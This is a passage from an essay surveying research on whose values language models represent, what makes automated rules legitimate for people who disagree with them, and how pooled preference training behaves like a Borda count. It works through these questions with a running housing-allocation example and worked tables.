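On policies where experts disagree, long-term trustees moved towards the model's default opinion, which it gave when it was not voting for anybody. Average support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% under delegates to 92% under trustees. Across these policies, GPT-4o's votes matched its default opinion 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. On policies where experts largely agree, trustees moved towards the expert view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The shifts were largest for profiles of Republicans and people on low incomes.

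Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees vote better on settled questions but with more bias on contested ones. A simpler reading is that the model may have voted for its own default opinion in both cases, since every model's default already agreed with the experts on the settled questions. The voters were also invented, so nobody could object that the model had misjudged their long-term interests. That matters because Pitkin's own answer to the dispute was that a representative should promote people's interests in a way that leaves them with no objection to what is done in their name. A trustee model would meet that condition only if Bruno could turn down the ground-floor flat.

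### Averages, groups and individuals

Even if a model only has to resemble people, it could resemble the population's average, each group, or each person. Matching averages guarantees very little about how well the model matches individuals. For example, ten residents might each rate, from 0 to 10, how much waiting time should count, while a model gives one answer for tenants and another for homeowners.

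| Group | Residents' answers | Group average | Model's answer | Residents whom the model gets right to within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 0, 1, 5, 9, 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Homeowners | 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 7 | 7 | 1 of 5 |

The model matches both group averages, and therefore the city's average of 6, but it misstates the views of eight residents out of ten.

Matching the spread of views doesn't fix this either. If a chatbot draws its answers at random from the city's 40–35–25 split and speaks for a randomly chosen resident, it names that resident's priority with probability 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%. A chatbot that always said "need" would do slightly better, at 40%, even though it would be wrong for the other 60% of residents. The chatbot that matches the split is more useful to a planner who wants to know how divided the city is, but it shouldn't be used to speak for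 an individual resident like Bruno.

Political theorists noticed the problem with groups long before language models existed. Iris Marion Young's example is a Latino representative who speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. She thought this difficulty arises whenever one person represents many. She wanted representation to leave people "in their plurality" without forcing a common identity on them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) raises the same issue for software that stands in for a political party, because the software has to combine the members' views without reducing the party's internal diversity.

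Much technical work aims to represent groups. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, steered a model towards the views of particular countries and American political affiliations by showing it examples of each group's answers. Labels a model inferred without human help worked about as well as real survey answers. With the inferred labels, the model gave a country's most common answer 72% of the time and an affiliation's 82% of the time. Compared with simply naming the group, the examples improved results substantially for Turkey and Jordan but gave no significant improvement for Nigeria, Russia or American Independents. Even a model with a perfect score would only reproduce each group's most common answer, so it would not represent a Russian who disagreed with most Russians.

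*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics, trust and other matters. The researchers rewrote the answers of about 93,000 respondents as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, they gave a model up to 200 of that person's statements and had it choose the person's answers to 39 other questions.

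The models of 2024 were right between 55% and 65% of the time on the easier version, which grouped similar answers together and on which random guessing scored 45%. The detailed results for GPT-4o suggest that it made poor use of what it read:

| Method | Accuracy on the easier version |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's own statements | 63.5% |
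| Most common answer worldwide, the same for everybody | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the respondents most like the person | 73.7% |
| Small model trained on the survey | 74.7% |

Always predicting the world's most common answer, regardless of the individual, would have been slightly more accurate than GPT-4o with 200 facts about the person's values. The comparison is not quite fair, since this method relies on survey data that GPT-4o was not given. But it means that accuracy of around 64% is no evidence that a model has captured anything particular to the person. The trained model is better evidence that individual prediction is possible, because it was about ten percentage points more accurate than predicting the most common answer. It still got a quarter of the answers wrong, and about 40% on the version with finer distinctions.

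Jiang and colleagues also found that once GPT-4o had a person's statements, adding demographic facts made only a small, statistically insignificant difference. Knowing that Clara is a 45-year-old woman is a poor substitute for knowing what she thinks. GPT-4o scored about 79% on happiness and well-being but only 58% on economic values, which are closer to the dispute about the housing list.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that several proposals for using language models in democracy depend on predicting what individuals would say about policies they haven't seen. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) go further and train models to take particular people's places in a discussion. More accurate predictions would make such a model a better likeness of the person, but whether it has any authority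 to represent them depends on what they agreed to and can take back.

### Whose values do models express?

Most chatbots aren't built to represent a particular person or group, but their answers may still be closer to some people's values than to others'. Researchers first measured this by giving models opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far apart the answers are. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale and the model always picks the next step down, it is off by one step out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. If it always picks "not at all", it scores 0.

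On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on climate change. Models trained with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Davinci, an OpenAI model without such training, scored 0.77 for agreement with both liberals and very conservative Americans. Text-davinci-003, which had the training, agreed less with both groups, scoring 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative Americans. One reason is that it tended to give a single dominant answer where people are divided. For example, it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

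*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions and one Anthropic model. The model's answers were closest to average opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But they could also be far from all of them. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

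Telling the model to answer as somebody from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's average, but they sometimes relied on stereotypes. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, while the model gave that answer 74% of the time when responding as a Russian. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that their country averages did not show the disagreement within each country.

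These models are long out of date. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 newer ones, using individuals' choices between answers instead of country averages and survey questions. The study showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 everyday requests each, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and had them choose among four answers to each request. One answer was a model's ordinary reply, and the researchers selected the other three to express opposite values or a balance between them. Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and security against self-expression. The 21 models then wrote their own answers, and another model judged which values these expressed.

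People in all five countries differed widely, with substantial numbers in every combination of the two contrasts. Nearly all of the models' English answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues report that these answers match the preferences of 41% of people. To get this figure, they took the lowest score that any model got on each contrast and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the models, though the models' answers may still have been useful to them.

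Two features of the design probably exaggerate the gap. The main analysis leaves out cases where people picked the ordinary reply, so it discards some evidence that they liked models' default answers. Each person's score also rests on only about 14 relevant choices, while the models answered every request, so some of the variation among people is noise. Neither seems likely to explain why all 21 models are in the same corner. The models' positions also varied by language, and some gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi.

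The lean seems to come more from default behaviour than from a lack of ability. When a model produced four separate answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, compared with 60% when the instructions asked for four answers representing diverse values.

Asking a model for a particular country's outlook is less dependable. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave different countries similar scores, near the middle of almost every scale, and that these scores differed markedly from the survey data. So a model may exaggerate what is distinctive about a country, as in the Russian example, or nearly erase it.

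The largest recent study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), examined 309,815 real conversations involving three of the company's models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each reply. Researchers controlled for the topic, the task and the values that users themselves expressed, then condensed the results into four scales. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and put the most weight on rigour in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude identical business plans may therefore get different impressions of how good the plan is. Of the three models, Opus 4.7 was the most cautious and Sonnet 4.6 the warmest.

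These average tendencies are small. The models' positions on the scales were at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall mean, and the four scales together capture 15% of the variation in values. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the same family of models produced both the labels and the replies, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out a language bias in the labelling. The study also compares Claude only with itself and has no data on what Hindi or Russian speakers want, so it cannot show whether the warmer Hindi replies fit Hindi speakers' values. Anthropic says it does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

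### Do the results depend on how researchers ask?

A person who supports higher pensions will usually still support them if a survey lists the options in reverse. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that we cannot assume the same of models. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions, reversed the order of the options, and switched between answers in words and answers in numbers. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally sensible studies might therefore place the same model near different countries because they used different formats.

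They found similar instability in a hiring task, where models compared cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating shifted their average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same change had almost no effect on preferences about hierarchy, so a researcher who tested only that dimension would have thought the models were stable.

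Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers forced the model to choose between saving people from one country and people from another. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they forced a choice, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and all 11 countries came out equal. Flanigan and Si's objection to forced choices between kidney patients applies here too, because a method that does not allow "neither" will record a preference even if there is none.

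Another of their tests is less convincing. They prompted models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were about two to six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. But the human data describe whole countries, and aggregating opinions makes them look more alike. A typical German's answers might also be further from the German average than the French average is.

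Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and some of the earlier findings are more reliable than others. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different prompts and with the options in different orders, so the poor match they found does not depend on a single layout. The ranking of countries by Durmus and colleagues is more doubtful, because it comes from one model and a change of format could outweigh the small differences between countries. It is also unsafe to label a model with a national culture based on a few questions. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, in both the human data and the models' answers.

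Zhang and colleagues' finding that models lean towards secular and self-expressive answers is the most robust of these results. The models wrote freely, so there were no options to reorder, and changing the randomness of their output did not reliably broaden the values they expressed. But the finding depends on the 60 requests the researchers chose and on an automated judge whose labels matched their own 80% to 91% of the time. A consistent bias in the judge could shift the results for all the models in one direction, so repeating the study with human judges would be more useful than another opinion poll.

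## What could make one rule legitimate for people who disagree with it?

Even if researchers could measure a model's values perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which values to apply to people who disagree about them. Suppose the city council makes need count double, so Amina gets the flat. Bruno thinks the council chose the wrong rule, but he may accept the result if he thinks the council had the right to choose, much as people accept a government they voted against. *Legitimacy* is the standing of a decision-maker or procedure to decide for people, including those who think the outcome is wrong.

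### Accuracy and fairness are not enough

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) imagine a skilled investor who cares about a friend and would manage the friend's money better than the friend does. None of this gives her a right to take over the friend's finances.

The same goes for a housing list. Suppose a software supplier quietly replaces the council's weights with its own. The new model predicts homelessness more accurately and has the same error rates for every ethnic group. Bruno can still object that nobody authorised the supplier to decide what the city owes him, and the model's better statistics don't address that objection.

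In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about power: what people use it for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. He calls the last "authority", though most philosophers call it legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt classify accuracy, efficiency and fairness as "how" questions. They criticise the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* for treating inaccurate predictions and unjustified targets as failures of legitimacy.

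The separation is only partial. If the council authorises a supplier only to build an accurate model, the supplier has no authority to build an inaccurate one. Good ends can also justify a particular use of illegitimate power. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime had no right to rule but still had reason to enforce the law against murder.

Popularity isn't enough to make a rule legitimate either. The public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out, and people tend to stop questioning institutions they deal with every day.

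Automation raises a new question of legitimacy when it gives somebody a new power. A council that already has the right to allocate homes needs no new mandate to have a computer add up the points. As an example of a new power, Stone and Mittelstadt cite Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a risk score that American judges use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. By designing the score, the company gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A supplier that decides to measure housing need by predicting who will enter a shelter has likewise made part of the city's housing policy.

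### Good outcomes

Some philosophers think only results matter. According to Wielinga and Buijsman's *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024), Holm argued in 2023 that accuracy and fairness fully account for an algorithm's legitimacy in medical referrals. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is a more general version of this idea. He thought people have reason to obey the law insofar as they do better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. This is persuasive in the case of a liver patient, who can't estimate her own chance of surviving five years and would gain nothing by insisting on her guess.

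But an outcome theory needs an agreed measure of success. In the liver scheme, for example, no one could use survival statistics to choose between the possible goals. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on AI in medicine, argues more generally that technical testing can provide evidence about safety and performance but cannot justify a system's purpose or trade-offs to the public.

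An outcome theorist might reply that voting is a good way to find the right goal. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this under certain conditions. If 1,001 residents vote independently between two options, and each has a 55% chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but this falls to about 0.1% if each has a 45% chance.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, although weaker versions exist. A panel of experts could also use the theorem to defend its own votes. The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer to find, but people favour a vote partly because they are unsure whether there is a correct answer.

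### Consent

If Bruno freely agrees to let the city rank him, the ranking does not override his freedom, because he chose to be ranked. His agreement counts only if he knows what he is agreeing to and has a reasonable alternative. Few applicants could work out how a given set of weights would affect them, and the city offers no other list. Amina, who lives in a shelter with a child, cannot reasonably refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt think this is a general problem, because poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives and so are the most likely to face systems they never validly accepted.

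Better disclosure would help with the lack of information, and consent is more plausible when little is at stake. Clara can stop using a chatbot if she dislikes its tone. But her consent doesn't cover a patient whose doctor writes notes with the same chatbot. Switching to another chatbot also wouldn't help her much if she wanted more traditional answers, since all 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned the same way.

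Another reply keeps the idea of consent but bases it on what people could reasonably accept, whether or not they ever agreed. Rubel, Castro and Pham point out in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* that most people never agree to their government either. On this view, legitimacy depends on whether the council can offer reasons that Bruno could accept.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

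Rawls held that political power is legitimate when those who hold it follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. Officials should justify these essentials with *public reasons*, which do not depend on any one religion or philosophy of life. Bruno can recognise that a shelter is a bad place to bring up a child, even if he gives this less weight than the council does. He could reasonably reject the claim that God wants the city's land to stay with its oldest families. Rawls's idea is appealing because it treats the loser as owed an explanation in terms he shares.

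Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought this idea to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, which can be done without first identifying the true ones.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue against two common views, that a model should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both views are incomplete. If Bruno's cousin asks a chatbot whether it was fair that a newcomer got the flat, it could defend allocating flats by need or by place in the queue, and either answer might be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling also think both views offer the wrong kind of justification. They write, in a passage that Steingrüber and Baum quote, that building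 one moral outlook into a widely used system may amount to "unjust value imposition or even domination".

Gabriel and Keeling propose instead to align models with principles that come out of fair processes, which they describe as the fair treatment of claims. On this view, Bruno can demand that whoever chose the chatbot's principles gave his claim a fair hearing, but not that the chatbot share his opinion of the queue. They also think such processes would produce fuller principles, which could vary with the context, so a housing office and a chatbot might properly follow different ones.

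One possible fair process is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this idea with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil were more likely than people who knew their position to choose principles that put the worst-off first, and to stand by that choice on reflection. In the city, this might favour Amina if residents agreed that she was worse off than a man who had spent nine years in a cramped flat.

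Stone and Mittelstadt mainly object that public justification leaves too much undecided. Rawls meant it for constitutional essentials, but the people who run automated systems have to settle far more detailed questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to prevent one crime. The city has the same difficulty, because there are respectable public reasons for considering need, waiting time and local ties. The council can use public justification to rule out points for belonging to a particular church, but not to decide which of the three criteria should count double.

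One reply is that some AI systems now belong to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that shape people's lives. Gabriel made this argument in 2022, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept it for some systems. Philosophers disagree about which institutions the basic structure includes. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only those with legal power to coerce, which would leave out private companies. But even if the housing model belongs to the basic structure, that doesn't settle which weights it should use. Gabriel and Keeling's appeal to fair processes is the better reply, because a process can produce an answer when shared reasons don't. Somebody still has to decide which processes are fair.

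### Why neutrality is harder for a model

Many liberals want the state to be neutral between reasonable ways of life. They ask only that it can justify its laws without claiming that one way of life is better than another, even if those laws affect people unequally. Lazar argues that this neutrality is harder to achieve with algorithms than with laws.

He compares law to the banks of a river. A law can forbid threats and leave the rest of what people write to each other unregulated, but the designers of a social media feed must put every post somewhere in the ranking. A developer is in a similar position when the cousin asks about the flat. The chatbot has to present the arguments in some order and tone, and a refusal to answer is also someone's choice.

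Lazar adds that people offline can do most things unless a law forbids them, whereas on a platform they can do only what its designers have made possible. Designers therefore bear more responsibility for what users do, and can't easily permit something without seeming to endorse it. He also thinks that a hands-off approach, which can work tolerably well offline, tends to produce a "toxic mess" online.

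The point about endorsement is the least convincing for chatbots. A model can help Clara write a letter in favour of local ties, and help Bruno write one in favour of the queue, without taking either side. But Lazar claims only that neutrality is harder to achieve, and the need to choose an order, a tone and a default answer is enough to support that. He concludes that designers should aim for liberal pluralism even if they can't be neutral. The council is in a slightly easier position, because although any weights will favour somebody, it can defend them without ranking newcomers' lives against those of lifelong residents.

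### An equal say

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. They argue that all shared rules limit people's freedom, so the real objection to power is that some people have more of it than others. Democracy answers this by giving each citizen equal influence. If the council campaigned on putting need first and won, Bruno lost to neighbours who each had no more votes than he did. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly proposes that power is legitimate when people whose preferences lose out can think "that is just tough luck", and need not suspect that somebody has imposed their will on them.

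Critics say that equal influence is impossible in practice, since representatives have more power than voters and most people can't judge technical questions. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that elections, clear manifestos and appeals can keep representatives accountable. On expertise, they point out that a parliament gives insurers a general power to set premiums and limits how they may use it, but doesn't set each person's premium itself. Legislators could likewise set the limits for automated decisions and leave the technical work to experts.

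This division of labour works only if politicians decide the weights and the prediction target, which are easily mistaken for technical details. A council that voted for "a fair and accurate system" and left the rest to its supplier would have authorised very little of the rule that the system applies.

Unequal wealth and education also give some people more political influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an imperfect vote still confers some legitimacy. A harder problem is that the voters and the people affected may be different groups. Amina came to the city recently and may not be on the electoral roll. With chatbots the mismatch is much larger. Erman observes in *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* that a few multinational companies will probably build most public-sector AI for a world market, while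 officials use it under local laws and conditions. National regulators can limit what such a system does in their own country, but no electorate includes everyone the system affects.

### Standing as equals

One vote among thousands gives Bruno almost no influence, but relational theorists argue that it gives him a certain standing, because fair procedures are part of how people treat each other as equals. Wielinga and Buijsman base their argument on Iris Marion Young's account of *domination*, in which people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable power in return. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants often introduce algorithms on their own authority. Residents then have no part in deciding how those systems will affect them, and on Young's account this is wrong even if the systems work well.

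For Wielinga and Buijsman, a procedure must give affected people a *voice*, meaning a real opportunity to speak, and decision-makers must show *benevolence*, meaning that they take people's needs seriously and make this clear. Some of the evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change its division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

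Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another explanation for the experiment's findings, which is that people may have approved of the result because they tried the alternatives and found none better. The experiment also measures only what people feel, so Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction between popularity and legitimacy applies here too. A council could hold friendly meetings that never change anything and still see satisfaction rise. The argument from domination is stronger because it depends on whether Bruno and Amina have any power over the people who rank them, not on how people feel.

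### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for new democratic bodies to govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply to four of his arguments.

He argues that AI has no pervasive effect by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has the relevant power. On his view, if the housing office is legitimate, its software needs no separate vote. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that search engines and social networks would not have their influence, or even exist, without their algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt add that the argument overlooks new powers like Northpointe's.

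Himmelreich also thinks new bodies would be redundant, since elected legislatures can already regulate AI. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that requires AI-generated text to carry a watermark. Such a law would not mean the public had decided to let companies replace translators with AI. France's housing law similarly leaves part of the decision open, since it requires points scales but lets local authorities set most of the weighting.

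He also objects that people call for democracy after injustices such as discriminatory hiring software, although a vote may do nothing to stop discrimination. Wielinga and Buijsman think that effective representation of the people harmed would probably help, but say this is not their main reason for wanting it, since people have a claim to be included whether or not the results improve. That reply leaves much of his objection unanswered, because somebody who cares mainly about ending discrimination may do better with a strong regulator than with a citizens' panel.

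Finally, participation takes time and money, which marginalised people lack. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge this, and warn that developers may use people's unpaid knowledge to make a product run more smoothly. They suggest paying participants, recording their views so that anyone can check what effect those views had, and involving them more in governing systems than in designing them. They think it is unfair to ask for participation where it can't be effective.

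The two sides are closer than the title of Himmelreich's paper suggests. Stone and Mittelstadt also want to work through existing legislatures and regulators, and cite him in support. An elected council may well be enough for the weights on the housing list. His case is weaker for choices that no elected body knows about, because a council can't supervise a target that its supplier chose without telling it.

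### May a private developer settle contested values?

Lazar argues that when chatbot companies "align" a model, they exercise power over its users, because they decide what it will help people to do. He describes how Anthropic used a written constitution to train its Claude models. One copy of a model wrote two answers to each request, and another copy judged which better fitted a principle from the constitution. Anthropic used these judgements to train a reward model, which then shaped Claude's behaviour. The first constitution took principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles overlapped and conflicted, and had no order of priority, so the model itself had to do much of the interpreting.

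A better document would reduce this problem but not remove it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference data. Even if the public wrote the constitution, the model's training would settle many cases that no voter had considered.

Anthropic publishes a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Publishing these documents lets outsiders criticise the values a company has chosen, which is better than keeping the rules secret, but it does not give the company a right to choose values for everyone else. Lazar makes a similar point about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. He thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks the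 authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

Developers can reasonably argue that a chatbot must have some default behaviour and that customers who dislike it can leave. Companies may also already have legitimate power to design their products within the law. A chatbot does not threaten users when it refuses a request, and Steingrüber and Baum ask whether alignment coerces users at all. They think the case for democratic control partly depends on the answer.

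Lazar argues that control doesn't require coercion. He imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. It needs no police because nobody can disobey, yet its residents could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide. They would also have lost the chance to break a law openly in protest. And while an ordinary law has to be public to guide people's behaviour, designers who remove an option need not announce the rule.

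Today's chatbots are very different from Pre-Emptopolis because people can use other tools or none. How far a developer may settle contested values therefore depends on what the model does. For one adult's private questions, a published default that she can change or abandon seems acceptable. Developer defaults become harder to defend as alternatives become scarcer and more of the effects fall on other people. The defence fails when a city ranks its housing applicants with a general-purpose model and lets the developer's defaults decide whether need or waiting time takes priority. Customers' freedom to leave doesn't help Amina, because the customer is the city. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) notes that a transparent and well-functioning system can still serve one group's goals at another's expense.

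Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, compare AI developers with unelected officials and car designers, who also make morally controversial decisions for the public. They suggest that people have good reason to accept these decisions when elected bodies indirectly supervise the decision-makers, and when the decision-makers can give reasons that allow others to contest the result. Schuster and Kilov think that three leading alignment methods, including human feedback and written constitutions, lack this kind of legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods are only ways of putting values into a model, and that either experts or the public could supply the values. That seems right about the methods, but the way companies use them now is still open to the criticism.

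### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Although these theorists disagree about what makes power legitimate, several would ask similar things of the city. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, which examines a decision-support system at Sweden's public employment service, suggests first discarding clearly inferior options. For conflicts between fundamental democratic values, it then calls for public, inclusive deliberation that relies on relevant reasons and allows appeals. Lazar wants people to be able to influence the rules, see how officials apply them, hold those officials to account and, as a last resort, resist. Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), adds that cities should have to periodically recommission their AI systems and should write expiry clauses into the contracts.

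| Condition | What the city would do | Why it matters for outcomes | Why it matters for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Publish the target and the weights, and explain why need counts double | Outsiders can spot a bad target | Residents can hold the council to its reasons |
| A route of challenge | Let applicants contest their scores and the rule itself before somebody who can change them | Mistakes come to light | Applicants gain some power over the people who rank them |
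| Power to revise | Let the scale expire unless the council renews it | Old weights may no longer suit the city | Those who lost can try again |

A legal right to have a decision reviewed is one form of challenge, but reviewing a single score doesn't change the weights, which are what Bruno objects to.

The accounts conflict over what to do when a more accurate model is harder to explain. An outcome theorist would accept an opaque model for allocating organs if it saved enough lives. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, procedural fairness requires explanation, and developers should aim for both good results and an explicable process as far as they can. Erman suggests sorting decisions by type. Simple rule-based software may be enough for routine applications, but officials can't fully hand over to machine learning decisions that involve value judgements without losing democratic legitimacy.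 On that view, a computer could add up a housing applicant's points but shouldn't decide how much each factor counts.

They also disagree about how much authority a fair vote gives a rule. Suppose the council holds an open debate and then votes to make local ties count double. Clara gets the next flat, and a year later an audit shows that families are staying longer in shelters. Somebody who judges by outcomes and gives most weight to need would say people are no longer obliged to obey the rule. A democrat would say they are, until the council changes it. A Rawlsian's answer would depend largely on whether the council defended local ties with reasons that newcomers could accept. A relational egalitarian would want to know whether Amina, who may have had no vote, had any real say before the council decided.

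## What happens when one model learns from the pooled judgements of people who disagree?

Developers usually train a chatbot by *pooling* annotators' comparisons, which means fitting one reward model to all the comparisons without recording who made each one. Pooling works well if people want the same things and their judgements differ only because of mistakes. If they want different things, the reward model can give a higher score to an option that serves them worse on average than the alternative. It can also score one option above another when everyone prefers the reverse.

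### One score for everyone

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a person's utilities for two options are *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*), the chance that she picks *x* is

σ(β × (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The number β measures how consistent she is. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she always picks the option she values more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call β the temperature in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, although other researchers call it the inverse temperature because a higher β means less noise.

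To pool, a developer looks for the scores *r* that make this sum as large as possible, with one term for each comparison:

Σ log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The resulting scores describe one imaginary annotator whose preferences best fit all the answers. This annotator, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", need not resemble any real person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general reproduce the choices of a mixed population, even if each member follows such a model.

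Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled judgements puts options in the same order as a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places lower. The result holds if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each option any score. The best-fitting scores correctly predict each option's overall share of wins, because otherwise raising or lowering that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share of wins, so the option that wins most often across all its comparisons gets the highest score.

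In the city, suppose the 40% of residents who put need first rank the applicants Amina, Bruno, Clara. The 35% who put waiting first rank them Bruno, Clara, Amina, and the 25% who put local ties first rank them Clara, Amina, Bruno. If everybody answers consistently, the comparisons come out like this:

| Applicant | Wins against Amina | Wins against Bruno | Wins against Clara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
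| Amina | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Bruno | 35% | – | 75% | **55%** |
| Clara | 60% | 25% | – | 42.5% |

Pooling puts Bruno first, although 65% of residents would rather house Amina than him. It also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If a quarter of Amina's supporters pretended to rank Bruno last, his average would drop to 50% and Amina would come first.

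### The comparisons hide how much people care

In a simpler case, the city has to choose between two rules, A and B. Sixty percent of people mildly prefer A, and 40% strongly prefer B. The temperature is 10.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 95% |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 1 | almost never |
| Everyone | 0.36 | **0.58** | 57% |

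A wins about 57% of the comparisons, so pooling picks A, even though B gives residents more on average. The minority's preference is over three times as strong as the majority's, but this hardly affects the data, because a gap of 0.3 already makes people choose their favourite 95% of the time and a gap of 1 can add at most five percentage points. The data would better reflect how strong people's preferences are if their choices were less consistent. At a temperature of 1, the majority would pick A only 57% of the time and the minority 27%, so B would win about 55% of the comparisons and pooling would pick B.

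In a second city where all residents are alike and value A at 0.529 and B at 0.5, A would also win 57% of the comparisons. B is the better rule in the first city and A in the second, but a developer with anonymous answers sees the same data from both. Changing the voting rule doesn't help, because the 57% is the only information available. A voting rule that chose B despite its narrow loss would be right about the first city and wrong about the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility.

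One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. Pooling all the students' feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most of them a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

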